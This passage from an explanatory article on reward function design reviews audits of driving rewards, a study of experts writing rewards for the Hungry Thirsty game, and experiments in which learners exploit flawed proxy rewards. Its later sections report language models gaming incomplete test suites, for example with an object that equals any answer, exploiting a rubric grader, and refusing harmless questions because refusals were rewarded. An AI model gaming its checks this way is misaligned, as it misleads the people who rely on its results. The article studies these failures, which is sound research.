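Seven of the nine reward functions rank the crash above the parked car. One of the seven was written for the racing game, where safety on real roads does not apply, and excluding it leaves six of eight. Knox and colleagues did not calculate returns for the nine papers outside the closely studied group, but they expected a similar proportion to fail, based on reading the formulas.

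The usual cause is that points for driving accumulate at every step, while a crash is penalised only once, by a fixed amount. In the highway task, a car at top speed gains one point per step and loses ten for a collision. At the 30 steps a second that Knox and colleagues assumed, a third of a second at top speed offsets the collision penalty. In the CARLA reward, as they reconstruct it, the car gains one point for every metre travelled, loses 0.00002 points for a collision that wrecks it, and loses another two for leaving its lane. The two functions that pass the test give no points for progress along the way. One rewards only arrival, and the other has no positive rewards.

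These returns depend on assumptions, such as a one-kilometre route where a paper did not give the length. But the margins are wide enough that, at the assumed speeds, all seven functions would still fail if the crash came ten seconds into the drive. Knox and colleagues also left out discounting, which nearly all the papers used in training and which would tend to make a late crash look better.

In every row of the table, the completed drive has the highest return, so a policy that can finish safely has no incentive to crash, even under a reward function that fails this test. The flaw matters when a safe finish is uncertain. A human driver facing thick fog or black ice may decide not to go. Under these seven reward functions, staying parked never has a higher return than driving, even if the car crashes, provided that it gets halfway first.

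### How many crashes a reward function tolerates

The two functions that pass the test could still tolerate far too many crashes. To measure this, Knox and colleagues use an idea from utility theory. Suppose that a car which sets out has a probability p of completing the drive and otherwise crashes halfway. At some value of p, setting out and staying parked have the same expected return:

G(idle) = p × G(success) + (1 − p) × G(crash)

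Solving for p gives the indifference point:

p = [G(idle) − G(crash)] / [G(success) − G(crash)]

Suppose a reward function gives one point per kilometre on a 10 km route, a penalty of 50 for a crash and nothing for staying parked. A completed drive returns 10, and a crash halfway returns 5 − 50 = −45. Driving and staying parked have the same expected reward when the probability of completing the drive is p = 45/55, or about 0.82, which means 4.5 completed drives for every crash. The completed drives cover 45 km and the crashed one covers 5 km, so the break-even rate is one crash per 50 km. Dividing the penalty by the reward per kilometre gives the same answer, because a car needs 50 km to regain the points it loses in a crash.

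With a penalty of 2 instead of 50, the drive that ends in a crash returns 5 − 2 = 3. Staying parked returns 0, so no value of p makes parking the better choice.

In the intersection task from the table, p is (−1 + 10.1)/(0.8 + 10.1), or about 0.83, which means roughly five successful turns per crash. Each turn is only about 20 metres long, so the break-even rate is one crash every 110 metres. The function for driving through a crowd is the strictest of the nine, with a break-even rate of one crash per 1.02 km. Its penalty grows with the square of the car's speed.

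Knox and colleagues compared these figures with the crash rate of American drivers aged 16 and 17, the group with the most crashes per kilometre. A sober driver of that age has roughly one police-reported crash per 75,000 km. Multiplying that rate by 37 to allow for a blood alcohol level above 0.08% gives roughly one crash per 2,000 km. None of the nine reward functions requires a car to drive more safely than this drunk teenager, and even the strictest would favour deploying a car that crashes about 2,000 times as often as the teenager does.

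The comparison is rough. Turning across traffic or driving through a crowd is more dangerous per kilometre than driving on an average stretch of road, so a fair standard for those tasks would be lower, but it would have to be lower by a factor of 2,000 for the strictest function to meet it. Knox and colleagues offer the two human figures only as loose bounds on what American society accepts, since it allows 16-year-olds to drive but forbids anyone to drive drunk.

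To decide how large the penalty should be, the researchers suggest expressing every attribute in money, so that designers can add them up without inventing weights. Some prices already exist. For example, in 2020 the US Department of Transportation valued the prevention of one statistical death at $11.6 million. Other attributes are harder to price, such as a passenger's fright when the car brakes late. The researchers knew of no one who had trained a driving policy on a reward function measured in money.

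### Why designers keep the penalty small

A practical argument for small crash penalties is that large ones can keep a car from learning to drive. An untrained car crashes constantly, so if it earns one point per kilometre and loses 75,000 for a crash, it first learns that moving leads to heavy losses. It may then settle on standing still, which gives it no driving experience to learn from.

Knox and colleagues reply that designers can start from a policy that already drives reasonably well, or start with a small penalty and raise it as the car improves. They object to keeping the penalty small permanently. Whether a given penalty discourages crashes without causing the car to stop depends on how well the car drives, so a penalty that suits a beginner is too low for a competent driver. They argue that the true reward describes the task and should not change with the learner's skill. Both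 proposals are plausible, but the article does not test them. It lists as future work a demonstration that a car can learn from a reward function that passes the checks.

*Generative Planning for Temporally Coordinated Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2022) sets the penalty for a collision at half of what the car has earned so far on the drive, up to 20 points. A car early in training therefore loses almost nothing, and the penalty grows as the car gets better. But because a crash never takes away more than half of the points earned, a drive that ends in one still scores higher than staying parked.

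Jaeger and colleagues deliberately kept the collision penalty small. Their reward function gives up to 100 points for completing the route and subtracts one for a collision, so a car that crashes halfway earns 49 points and a parked car earns zero. The function fails the crash test, but the policy trained with it clearly outperformed two earlier reinforcement learning planners in CARLA. Driving score is the percentage of the route completed, reduced for every infraction, and the policy scored 64, against 22 for Roach.

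This happens because a collision also ends the drive. A car that could have finished loses the 50 points it had yet to earn, which deters it much more than the one-point penalty, while a beginner still gains by moving. A reward function can therefore fail the crash test and still train a comparatively good driver. But the test does reveal a real gap in this function, because no level of danger would make refusing the trip the better choice.

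The same experiments show that a car may not move even with a small crash penalty. When Jaeger and colleagues trained with the Roach reward and used four times as much experience for each update, the policy got stuck not driving on many routes, because a stationary car scored well for its position and heading.

### Reward functions published since

The audit covers papers published up to about 2020. Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner (2024), in *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning*, found much the same practices in a larger set of driving papers. Most of these papers simply added up the terms for safety, progress, comfort and traffic rules. Others used weighted terms, and the designers often tuned the weights by hand. Nine papers left out comfort, and many used a flat collision penalty, which is the same for a gentle bump as for hitting a pedestrian at speed. At least seven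 of the papers also appear in the audit by Knox and colleagues, so the two sets of findings are not fully independent.

*A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (Delavari, Khanzada and Kwon, 2025) catalogues about 100 papers that used CARLA. Collision penalties, speed terms and penalties for straying from the lane centre or planned path were among the most common reward terms. The review's table lists 38 papers with a penalty for straying and 26 with a reward for reaching the goal, so shaping is evidently still normal. The review does not report the weights the papers gave these terms, so we cannot tell from it how many of the reward functions would fail the crash test.

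In the highway study *Adversarial Agent Behavior Learning in Autonomous Driving Using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Srinivasan, Paras and Bera (2025) gave an ordinary car 0.5 points for accelerating or keeping to top speed, 0.3 for being in the right-hand lane and −1 for a collision. Two fast steps in that lane earn 1.6 points, more than the 1 point lost in a collision. They report that with a larger reward for speed, the car did nothing but accelerate and soon crashed. After they lowered that reward, the car kept switching between empty lanes, so they added the reward for the right-hand lane and tuned that too.

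Other designers have penalized crashes more heavily. *Efficient and Generalized end-to-end Autonomous Driving System with Latent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) starts from an older reward function that subtracts 200 points for a crash and gives a car at full speed nearly eight points per step, so about 25 such steps offset a crash. For its own experiments, it adds a penalty of 200 whenever the car comes too close to a collision. *Beyond Policy Support* (2026) scores driving in chunks of 3.2 seconds and replaces a chunk's return with −5 if the car collides during it. Progress within that chunk therefore cannot offset the crash, although progress in earlier chunks still might.

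*Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (Distelzweig, Janjoš and colleagues, 2026) describes simulated cars trained to drive in a range of styles. Reaching the goal earns one point. A collision subtracts α plus a tenth of the car's speed in metres per second. The training program draws the weight α at random between 0 and 3 for each car and each run. This variation is deliberate, even when it produces a low value, because it teaches one network to drive both aggressively and cautiously.

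The crash test here uses an 80-metre route driven at 9 metres a second, gives a parked car zero, and ignores much smaller terms such as those for comfort and lane position. A crash halfway returns between −0.9 and −3.9, depending on α, which is less than the parked car gets, so the reward function passes. Like the intersection reward in the audit, it gives almost nothing for a drive that does not reach its destination. Its indifference point lies between one crash per 0.11 km and one per 0.35 km, which is still thousands of times the drunk teenager's crash rate.

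Low penalties have persisted in at least some recent work, but a handful of papers cannot show how common they are. That would take a new audit, and the checks are laborious. Abouelazm and colleagues found no other framework for validating reward functions, and considered it impractical to look for unintended incentives by hand in a domain as complex as driving. Software can do part of this work. *Model Checking for Reinforcement Learning in Autonomous Driving* (2024) describes a reward function and a vehicle as formal models, and uses a verification program to search them for violations of stated rules, such as a rule that no other reward may make up for a loss of safety reward. The designer still has to come up with the rules, but when the program finds a violation, it produces a counterexample, and the designer can repair the function before any training.

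### From the formula to the road

The indifference point describes the reward function, and a car trained with that function may crash much less often. When Distelzweig and colleagues set α to 3, their policy caused a collision in 3.7% of a set of scenes chosen for difficult interactions. At 80 metres per scene, that is about one crash per 2 km, while the reward function breaks even at one per 0.35 km. Cutting α to 0.3 reduced the penalty term to a tenth of its size but raised the collision rate only to 4.9%, an increase of about a third.

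An audit also cannot show whether a policy drives badly because its reward function is flawed or because training failed to optimise that function. To find out, a reader needs to know the return that the trained policy achieved as well as how it drove. Only three of the eight papers that Knox and colleagues criticised for reward shaping reported the return.

A learned policy may also be only one part of the car's software. Distelzweig and colleagues built a planner that follows hand-written rules and hands over to a learned policy only when none of its own plans is acceptable. In one set of tests on the difficult scenes, the learned policy alone caused collisions in 4.0% of scenes, and the combined planner did so in 0.8%. The learned policy had the same reward function in both cases.

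Knox and colleagues examined published research, much of it done in simulators, which limits what the audit can show about cars on public roads. Companies may use other objectives or surround a learned policy with other safeguards, and the 19 papers are not evidence of what companies do.

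## Studies of experts writing reward functions

Three of the auditors also took part in a study of how designers arrive at their formulas, which an audit of finished formulas cannot show. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) surveyed practitioners about their latest reward function, tested thousands of reward functions to see whether good ones stay good when the learner changes, and watched 30 people write one from scratch.

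The survey had 24 respondents from the AI research divisions of two large companies and from two American universities. All of them had designed a reward function in the past year, and half had most recently designed one for a robotics task. Twenty-two (92%) had refined theirs by trial and error.

Respondents could tick several answers about how they did this. Eighteen judged the reward function by watching the agent after training. Only two scored example trajectories, as in the audit's crash test. Thirteen had changed the reward function because learning had stalled at an unsatisfactory level, and seven because the agent was exploiting a loophole. Fifteen had started at least partly from someone else's reward function, such as a published one. Borrowing makes sense only if a reward function that works with one learner also works with another.

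### The Hungry Thirsty game

For the rest of the study, Booth and colleagues used a small game called Hungry Thirsty. An agent spends 200 steps on a four-by-four or six-by-six grid, with food in one corner, water in another and a few walls in between. At each step it can move one square, eat or drink. Eating works only at the food and only if the agent isn't thirsty, and it stops hunger for one step. Drinking at the water stops thirst, which has a 10% chance of returning at each step. The goal is to spend as many steps as possible without hunger, so a good agent drinks, walks to the food, eats until it gets thirsty and walks back to the water.

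A reward function for this game is a list of four numbers, one for each condition the agent can be in:

[hungry and thirsty, hungry only, thirsty only, neither]

In this format, the goal itself is [0, 0, 1, 1]. Many algorithms learn faster with a hint, such as a penalty for hunger or a bonus for not being thirsty. The researchers could check any reward function against the game's true score.

### Rankings that change with the learner

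Booth and colleagues chose each of the four numbers from nine values between −1 and 1 and discarded combinations that obviously teach the agent to stay at the water, which left 5,196 reward functions. They trained ten agents on each with Q-learning, a method that keeps a running estimate of the return from each action in each situation, and counted the steps without hunger over all 2,000 rounds of training. They then repeated the training with different discount factors and with a different learning rate, which sets how far each new experience shifts the estimates.

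Some reward functions did well in one set-up and badly in another. One gave 0.1 for being neither hungry nor thirsty and −1 for everything else. Agents trained with it averaged about 94,000 steps without hunger over the whole of training when the discount factor was 0.8, but fewer than 13,000 when it was 0.99. Each average comes from a thousand extra training runs, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

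To see how common such reversals were, the researchers ranked all the reward functions in each set-up and compared the rankings using Kendall's tau. Suppose four reward functions finish in the order A, B, C, D in one set-up and C, A, D, B in another. There are six pairs. Three keep their order (A and B, A and D, C and D) and three reverse it. Tau is the number of pairs that agree minus the number that disagree, divided by the number of pairs, which here is (3 − 3)/6 = 0. Identical rankings give 1 and opposite rankings give −1. The version in the study, tau-b, also corrects for ties:

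τ = (P − Q) / √((P + Q + X)(P + Q + Y))

P is the number of pairs that the two rankings put in the same order, and Q is the number they put in opposite orders. X is the number of pairs tied only in the first ranking, and Y is the number tied only in the second.

Training took too long to compare the algorithms on thousands of reward functions, so Booth and colleagues used 107 that participants in their observation study had written, and kept only ones that were correct in the easier layouts. They trained agents with Q-learning and with three neural-network methods, PPO, A2C and DDQN.

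| Set-ups compared | Reward functions | Kendall's tau |
|---|---|---|
| Discount factor 0.99 and 0.8 | 5,196 | 0.07 |
| Discount factor 0.99 and 0.5 | 5,196 | 0.04 |
| Discount factor 0.8 and 0.5 | 5,196 | 0.12 |
| Learning rate 0.25 and 0.05 | 5,196 | 0.11 |
| PPO and A2C | 107 | 0.25 |
| PPO and Q-learning | 107 | 0.13 |
| PPO and DDQN | 107 | −0.04 |
| A2C and Q-learning | 107 | −0.08 |
| A2C and DDQN | 107 | −0.01 |
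| DDQN and Q-learning | 107 | −0.06 |

A tau of 0.07 means that, ignoring ties, two reward functions rank in the same order at both discount factors 53.5% of the time, barely better than a coin toss. Even for PPO and A2C, the most similar pair of algorithms, the figure is only 62.5%.

Booth and colleagues call this overfitting. A reward function is overfit if it beats an alternative in the set-up where someone tuned it but loses to that alternative across the wider range of set-ups. They point out that overfitting also undermines comparisons between algorithms. If a team tunes a reward function for its new algorithm and then runs an older algorithm on the same function, the older one may lose only because the function wasn't tuned for it.

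The near-zero correlations probably overstate the problem somewhat. Each score averages only ten training runs, and noise pushes tau towards zero even when the underlying rankings agree. One function initially averaged about 232,000 steps without hunger under DDQN and 107 under A2C. When the researchers ran that comparison 30 more times, the averages were about 139,000 and 15,000, a much smaller gap but still a large one. The score also covers the whole of training, so a function that is slow to produce good behaviour ranks low. Changing the discount factor changes the return that the agent is maximising, so some difference in ranking is expected, but this doesn't apply to the learning rate, where tau was just as low.

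Some reward functions did work well in more than one setting. The best one at a discount factor of 0.99 was [−0.05, −0.05, 0.5, 0.5], which ignores thirst and is the true goal on a different scale. At 0.8 it averaged about 107,000 steps without hunger, against 88,000 for the function that had ranked first there in the original ten runs, and at 0.5 it did about as well as the original winner. The true goal itself was the best of the 107 functions for both PPO and A2C. But at the higher learning rate, the rescaled goal averaged 54,000 steps, against 77,000 for the winner.

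### Thirty people with an hour each

The observation study took place at four American research universities. All 30 participants had done research with reinforcement learning or passed an in-depth course on it. They had an hour to choose a reward function, an algorithm and its settings for Hungry Thirsty, and thought aloud while a researcher took notes. Each received $40, plus $10 if their agent finished in the top ten. After each training run they could look at a graph of the true score, watch the agent play and see where on the grid it had spent its time. The first 12 participants struggled with the six-by-six grid, so the researchers gave the other 18 the smaller one.

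Participants tried about four reward functions each on average. All the available algorithms could learn from the goal alone, but 97% of participants added hints.

The researchers calculated the best behaviour under each submitted reward function directly, so that luck in training could not affect the result, and compared its true score with the best possible. When the food and water were in neighbouring corners, 25 of the 30 functions passed. When they were in opposite corners, only 14 did. The other 16, or 53%, failed to encode the task, meaning that an agent that maximised the reward perfectly would not do what the designer wanted in every layout.

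They may have missed this partly because each training run used a single random layout, so a participant who trained only a few agents might never have seen the reward function fail. The test was also strict. A function failed if its best behaviour fell short of the top score in even one layout, so the 53% can include functions that nearly passed. But some functions failed completely, as the next example shows.

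### An agent that never stops drinking

Participant P25 submitted the reward function [−1.0, 0.3, −0.35, 1.0]. It gives −1 for being both hungry and thirsty, the worst state, and 1 for being neither, the best. P25 thought that being free of thirst was better than being free of hunger, so being only hungry gets 0.3 and being only thirsty gets −0.35. The best policy under this reward is to stand at the water and drink indefinitely, even though P25's reasoning sounds sensible.

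On the small grid, the food can be nine steps from the water. If the agent is lucky enough to reach the food without getting thirsty, it can eat ten times on average before it has to go back to the water, and it becomes thirsty again during the last of these meals.

| Stage of the trip | Steps | Reward per step | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walking to the food, hungry only | 9 | 0.3 | 2.7 |
| Eating, neither hungry nor thirsty | 9 | 1.0 | 9.0 |
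| Last meal, thirsty only | 1 | −0.35 | −0.35 |
| Walking back, hungry and thirsty | 9 | −1.0 | −9.0 |
| Drinking, hungry only | 1 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| **Whole trip** | **29** | | **2.65** |
| **Drinking for 29 steps instead** | **29** | **0.3** | **8.7** |

Staying at the water earns more than three times as much reward as a trip to the food on which the agent doesn't get thirsty. Most trips go worse than that, because the agent has a 61% chance of getting thirsty somewhere on the nine steps to the food, and then it has to turn back without eating, at −1 per step. By the true score, however, a trip without thirst is better than staying at the water, because it brings ten steps without hunger and drinking brings none.

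Removing the reward for being hungry but not thirsty would not be enough to fix this. With 0 in place of 0.3, the lucky trip would total −0.35 and staying put would total 0, because the agent loses nine points on the walk back. P25 presumably meant the penalty for being hungry and thirsty to push the agent towards food and water, but it makes going to the food too risky. If the food is only three steps from the water, making trips and staying to drink score almost the same, which helps explain why a flaw like this can go unnoticed in the easy layouts.

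P25 had scored each state separately by how good it was. But the learner adds up the scores, so its behavior also depends on how long the agent can stay in each state and what it must pass through to reach a better one. Booth and colleagues sorted everything participants had said during the sessions into themes and found the same habit in 83% of them. They considered it the main cause of the reward functions that failed to encode the task. About 30% of participants mentioned rewards accumulating. One of them, P23, explained that a positive reward for being hungry but not thirsty was a mistake, because the agent would collect it at the water "instead of searching for food". Yet P23's own reward function, [−0.05, 0.5, 0.5, 1.0], has this flaw when the food is far away.

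The habit resembles the flaw behind the audit's failed crash tests, where each term also looked reasonable until someone added the terms up over a whole drive.

### How much the participants overfitted

Booth and colleagues also checked whether people overfit their reward functions when tuning them by hand. They took every function that a participant had tried and trained fresh agents on it with standard versions of PPO, A2C and DDQN. They counted a participant as having overfitted if, under at least one of these algorithms, a function the participant had rejected beat the submitted one by more than 20,000 steps without hunger. Of the 22 participants who had tried several functions and submitted one that was valid in the easy layouts, 15 (68%) had overfitted. P20, for example, rejected a function that averaged 138,000 steps under DDQN and submitted one that averaged about 1,000.

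This figure needs more caution than the 53%. The margin of 20,000 is a total over 5,000 rounds of training, so it comes to only four steps in a round of 200. With three algorithms and several rejected functions, there were also many chances for one of them to come out ahead. In an appendix, Booth and colleagues also compare the average over all three algorithms, and by that measure 11 of 24 participants, or 46%, had overfitted. The participants were competing to submit the best combination of reward function, algorithm and settings, and nobody had asked them for a reward function that would work with other algorithms. A function that suits only its own algorithm is no handicap in that contest, but it becomes one when somebody later changes the algorithm or reuses the function in another project.

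Booth and colleagues suggest that designers define the reward twice, once to state the problem and once as a tunable setting of the learning algorithm. Knox and colleagues asked for a similar separation in the audit when they criticised papers for mixing shaping with the true reward.

### Overfitting on other tasks

Hungry Thirsty is a toy game, and Booth and colleagues list their reliance on it alone as a limitation. Later work has found that how well a reward function works depends on the learning algorithm in larger tasks too. In *FastTD3*, Seo, Sferrazza and colleagues (2025) trained a simulated G1 humanoid robot to walk. Designers usually tune walking rewards for PPO, the most common algorithm for this work, and with PPO the standard reward function produced a natural gait. When Seo and colleagues used their own faster algorithm, the same function made the robot jerk its arms so abruptly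 that they judged the gait unfit for a real machine. Stronger penalties fixed this, but with PPO those penalties made the robot walk too slowly to be useful. They judged the gaits by eye and warn that the return, the usual measure of success, may not show whether a policy is usable in practice.

The best weight for some parts of a reward function depends more on the algorithm's settings than it does for others. In *Combining Automated Optimisation of Hyperparameters and Reward Shape*, Dierkes, Hoos and colleagues (2024) trained PPO on a simulated moon lander with every combination of 100 values of a reward weight and 100 values of an algorithm setting, ten times each. The best weight on distance from the landing pad changed a great deal with the algorithm's settings, the best weight on speed changed less, and the best weight on tilting hardly changed.

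Dierkes and colleagues then had a program tune the reward weights, the algorithm's settings or both. For a simulated humanoid trained with the SAC algorithm, the score for distance travelled was 3,273 with the default values. Tuning only the settings raised it to 4,881, tuning only the weights to 5,284, and tuning both to 6,033. On two easier tasks, tuning both generally gave no improvement over the better of the two separate searches. They recommend tuning both together as standard practice. This gets a better policy out of a given algorithm but leaves the reward function as closely fitted to that algorithm as before.

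Some evidence also suggests that rewards can work with algorithms other than the one used to develop them. In *LLM-Empowered State Representation for Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a language model wrote extra reward terms and new ways to describe the situation to the learner, and a search refined both using the TD3 algorithm. Together, they still improved results when the researchers reused them with PPO and SAC, but because they were reused together, it isn't clear how much the rewards contributed. This result does not contradict the low correlations in Hungry Thirsty, because a reward function can help a new algorithm without being the best choice for it.

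### Later studies of designers

Two further user studies tested whether practitioners can judge a reward function without training an agent on it. In *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025) showed 11 practitioners pairs of reward functions for Hungry Thirsty, including some that Booth's participants had written. For each pair, the researchers asked which function would better serve a domain expert. The practitioners could see how the expert had ranked 12 example trajectories, and could read and watch the trajectories themselves.

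When shown only the reward functions, the practitioners picked the one that trained better agents 65% of the time, and six of the 11 did no better than guessing. One wrote that it was "very hard to just look at the reward function and guess". The six who spent longer on this version of the task than on versions with extra help also did worse on it, so more effort did not seem to help. Three people got every choice right unaided. The pairs were probably harder than average, because the researchers chose functions that differed in scale or that ranked states by their immediate reward. When the practitioners were given a score for how well each function agreed with the expert's ranking, their success rate rose to 93%.

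Participants in the 2026 moon lander study by Muslimani and colleagues were more experienced. All 11 held a master's degree or a doctorate and used reinforcement learning in their work. They tuned the eight weights to match an expert's preferences in 15 pairs of video clips. Five of them saw only the return their weights gave each clip. Agents trained on their final reward functions touched down on the landing pad 20% of the time on average, with a standard error of 20 percentage points. With only five people, this means one reward function worked almost every time and the other four almost never did. The six who also saw an agreement score averaged 63%. The groups are tiny, but four out of five qualified people failing on a standard practice problem is a poor result. Nobody could train an agent and watch it before submitting, so the study did not test the usual tuning loop.

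These studies are not fully independent, because some researchers worked on more than one. Booth and Knox also co-wrote the 2025 study, and Peter Stone, who co-wrote both the audit and the Hungry Thirsty study, also co-wrote the 2026 one. The three studies covered 52 sessions, mostly with students or researchers, and none with an engineer working on a product over months with colleagues to check the result.

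For the research group Epoch AI, Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people in industry about training language models rather than robots. The interviewees worked at AI companies and at start-ups that sell them training tasks. Each task comes with a grader, such as a set of software tests or a language model with a marking scheme, that scores the model's attempts. The interviewees consistently named resistance to reward hacking as the most important mark of quality. One worry was that a model asked to fix a program might look up the repaired version in the project's later history. A founder said that it took "many many iterations" to check a grader for such loopholes. These are the impressions of people who sell the tasks or buy them, and the article gives no error rates. The attempts are often easier to score than driving, because a program either passes its tests or fails them, but the designers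 still rely on repeated rounds of trial and repair.

Booth and colleagues could count errors only because Hungry Thirsty has a true score, and they acknowledge that their method would not easily carry over to tasks without one. Their participants saw that score after every training run, and more than half still submitted a reward function that failed in some layouts. People who write reward functions for cars or robot arms have no such score to check. They seem unlikely to do better without it, but no study has measured how often they make errors.

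## Experiments on flawed rewards and stronger learners

The harm a flawed reward function does may also depend on how capable the learner is. A weak learner may never find the behaviour that the function scores too highly, while a stronger one may find it and stick to it. Amodei and colleagues expected this in 2016. Researchers have since tested the idea by writing two reward functions for one task: a true reward, which represents the intended goal, and a proxy with a deliberate flaw. They train learners of different strengths on the proxy alone and score the resulting policies on both.

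### Nine planted flaws

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) did this in four simulations. One is the traffic simulation that Laidlaw and colleagues later reused, with a few self-driving cars among human drivers. In the pandemic simulation, the policy tightens or relaxes social-distancing rules in a population modelled on Austin, Texas. The other two are a simulated patient with type 1 diabetes who needs insulin, and the Atari game Riverraid, in which a plane flies along a river and shoots at enemies.

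The experiments used proxy rewards with three kinds of deliberate error. A proxy with the wrong weights includes the right things in the wrong proportions. A proxy with the wrong concept replaces the goal with a different measurement, such as average speed instead of commuting time. A proxy with the wrong scope covers only part of the world. For example, if a city monitors speeds only on its highways, congestion may move to local streets.

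| Task | Flaw in the proxy | Kind of error | True reward as the network grew |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Penalty for acceleration too small | Weight | No fall |
| Traffic | Penalty for lane changes too small | Weight | Abrupt fall |
| Traffic | Average speed replaces commuting time | Concept | Abrupt fall |
| Traffic | Speed counts only near the merge | Scope | Abrupt fall |
| Pandemic | Health costs count too little | Weight | No fall |
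| Pandemic | Political cost left out | Concept | Abrupt fall |
| Riverraid | Smooth movement counts too little | Weight | No fall |
| Riverraid | Staying alive without shooting replaces the game score | Concept | No fall |
| Diabetes | Health risk replaces the cost of treatment | Concept | Fall, but not abrupt |

To make the learners stronger, Pan and colleagues mainly enlarged their neural networks, by a factor of 100 to 10,000. The true reward fell in five of the nine cases, including one of the four with wrong weights and three of the four with wrong concepts. Choosing what to measure may therefore matter more than fine-tuning the weights, but nine cases are too few to be sure.

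The experiments also tested longer training, finer control and better information as ways of making a learner stronger. The Riverraid player whose reward gave too little weight to smooth movement did no worse as its network grew, but with longer training its true reward rose and then fell. When the self-driving cars could control their acceleration more finely, the proxy reward stayed about the same and the true reward dropped. When more testing for infection gave the pandemic policy better information, its true reward fell slightly.

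Laidlaw and colleagues also reused the pandemic simulation, again with the political cost left out of the proxy. Their base policy had a true reward of −12.3. Training on the proxy lowered it to −29.6, and training on the true reward raised it to −2.7. The learning algorithm could therefore greatly improve the policy, but training on the flawed proxy made the policy much worse.

### The car that stays on the ramp

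The clearest of the abrupt changes produced the same blocked on-ramps that Laidlaw and colleagues later saw, with average speed standing in for commuting time. A small example shows why the change is abrupt. Imagine 19 human drivers on the highway and one self-driving car on the ramp, each with 900 metres to go. The numbers here are invented, and the simulation stops after ten minutes:

| What the self-driving car does | Its speed (m/s) | Speed of the other 19 (m/s) | Average speed (m/s) | Average commute (s) |
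|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merges clumsily | 5 | 15 | 14.5 | 66.0 |
| Merges smoothly | 15 | 18 | 17.9 | 50.5 |
| Stays on the ramp | 0 | 20 | 19.0 | 72.8 |

When a learner improves from a clumsy merge to a smooth one, the average speed rises and the average commute gets shorter. After that, the way to raise the average speed further is to avoid merging altogether. The self-driving car then loses 15 metres per second and its passenger never gets home, but the other 19 drivers each gain 2 metres per second, a total of 38, so the average speed still rises.

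Pan and colleagues observed the same switch. The car merged and slowed the others slightly when controlled by their smaller networks, but the larger networks stopped it on the ramp, which raised the proxy reward and sharply lowered the true reward. Pan and colleagues call a sudden change like this a phase transition, by analogy with water freezing at a certain temperature.

Tests on a smaller network would have missed the flaw because its behaviour gave no sign of it. In the invented example, a car that hesitates lowers the average speed, so training discourages hesitation until the learner discovers that stopping altogether earns more reward. A designer who compared networks of increasing size would see commutes getting shorter and expect the next network to do better still. One of the researchers reviewed 23 of the networks trained for this task and judged 16 acceptable and 7 problematic.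 The acceptable network they chose as a trusted reference had a single layer of four artificial neurons. The paper doesn't explain why it took a larger network to find a trick as simple as stopping.

Ordinary human traffic would not have shown the designer that average speed was a bad proxy, because average speed and the true reward are correlated there. Pan and colleagues measured the correlation in their learners' own driving and found it negative. But this check requires measuring the true reward, and it would not have caught most of the other flaws. In most of their tasks, the proxy and the true reward had a strong positive correlation, even in some where training on the proxy did harm.

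### Longer training and larger language models

Much of the newer work trains language models with automatic graders. In *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026) trained models to solve programming problems. The proxy reward was the share of tests a program passed in an incomplete set with three known loopholes. One loophole let a program pass tests by returning an object that counts as equal to any correct answer. The true reward was the share passed in a complete set of tests, which the models never trained on.

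For a model with 14 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network), the proxy reward climbed to 0.86, while the true reward peaked at 0.49 after about 100 training steps, then fell to 0.12. By the end, about 65% of the programs were hacks, meaning they passed at least 80% of the flawed tests but less than 10% of the complete ones. *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) reports a similar collapse. Ordinary training brought the proxy reward close to 0.9 within about 50 steps, but the true reward peaked at 0.505, dropped to 0.190 after one pass through the training data, and reached zero after two.

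The decline can also be mild. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained a model to answer medical questions. A cheap grading model, GPT-4o-mini, checked each answer against a list of criteria, and the training reward was the weighted share of criteria it marked as met. This reward rose until the end of training, but the score on HealthBench, an outside test of medical answers, peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. With a more accurate grader, the HealthBench score kept improving and then levelled off.

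These experiments all show that training for long enough on a flawed reward can undo earlier progress. The results for larger models are less consistent. In the programming experiment, the final share of hacks was 8% for a model with 1.5 billion parameters, 48% for one with 7 billion and 65% for one with 14 billion, so trying the tests only on the smallest model would have revealed little wrong with them.

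Mahmoud and colleagues compared models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters. A panel of three stronger grading models judged the larger models' answers to be better, but the larger models were no less prone to exploit the grader used in training. At all three sizes, the share of criteria newly marked as met by that grader that the whole panel rejected started near 39% and rose by about 25 percentage points during training.

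Pan and colleagues warned that extrapolating from past trends would not catch abrupt changes, but language models may show earlier signs of hacking. Beigi and colleagues regularly asked their model to explain how a given wrong program could pass the flawed tests. It could often do so about 60 steps before hacking became common in its own programs. When they switched to the true reward after hacking had set in, the hacks fell to 3%, but the model could still explain the loopholes. After they switched back to the flawed tests, hacking became common again in 22 steps, compared with 164 the first time. *SimHack* (2026) uses earlier reference runs to predict when hacking will start, and its predictions carried over to other model sizes and learning rates.

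### When stronger learners do better on both

In one of the Riverraid tasks, Pan and colleagues rewarded the plane for staying alive and penalised it for shooting, although the true reward was the game score, which normally comes from destroying enemies. Larger networks steered better and survived longer. They fired less but still scored more points, because the game also awards points for passing checkpoints. The proxy was wrong about shooting, but the skill it encouraged was also useful for the real goal. (Some agents did find a bug that kept the plane motionless at the start of the level, where it could survive indefinitely.)

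In *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) found less hacking in larger models. Their models had to answer harmless questions about images and refuse risky ones, but the reward strongly favored refusals and did not depend on whether an answer was right. A much larger model judged the results, classifying 42.6% of answers as hacking for a model with 2 billion parameters, 19.1% for one with 8 billion and 18.3% for one with 32 billion. Even the 32-billion-parameter model gave worse answers after this training than before it in 54.9% of comparisons. When the reward also depended on how answers compared with a reference, that model's average quality improved and its hacking rate fell to 11.9%.

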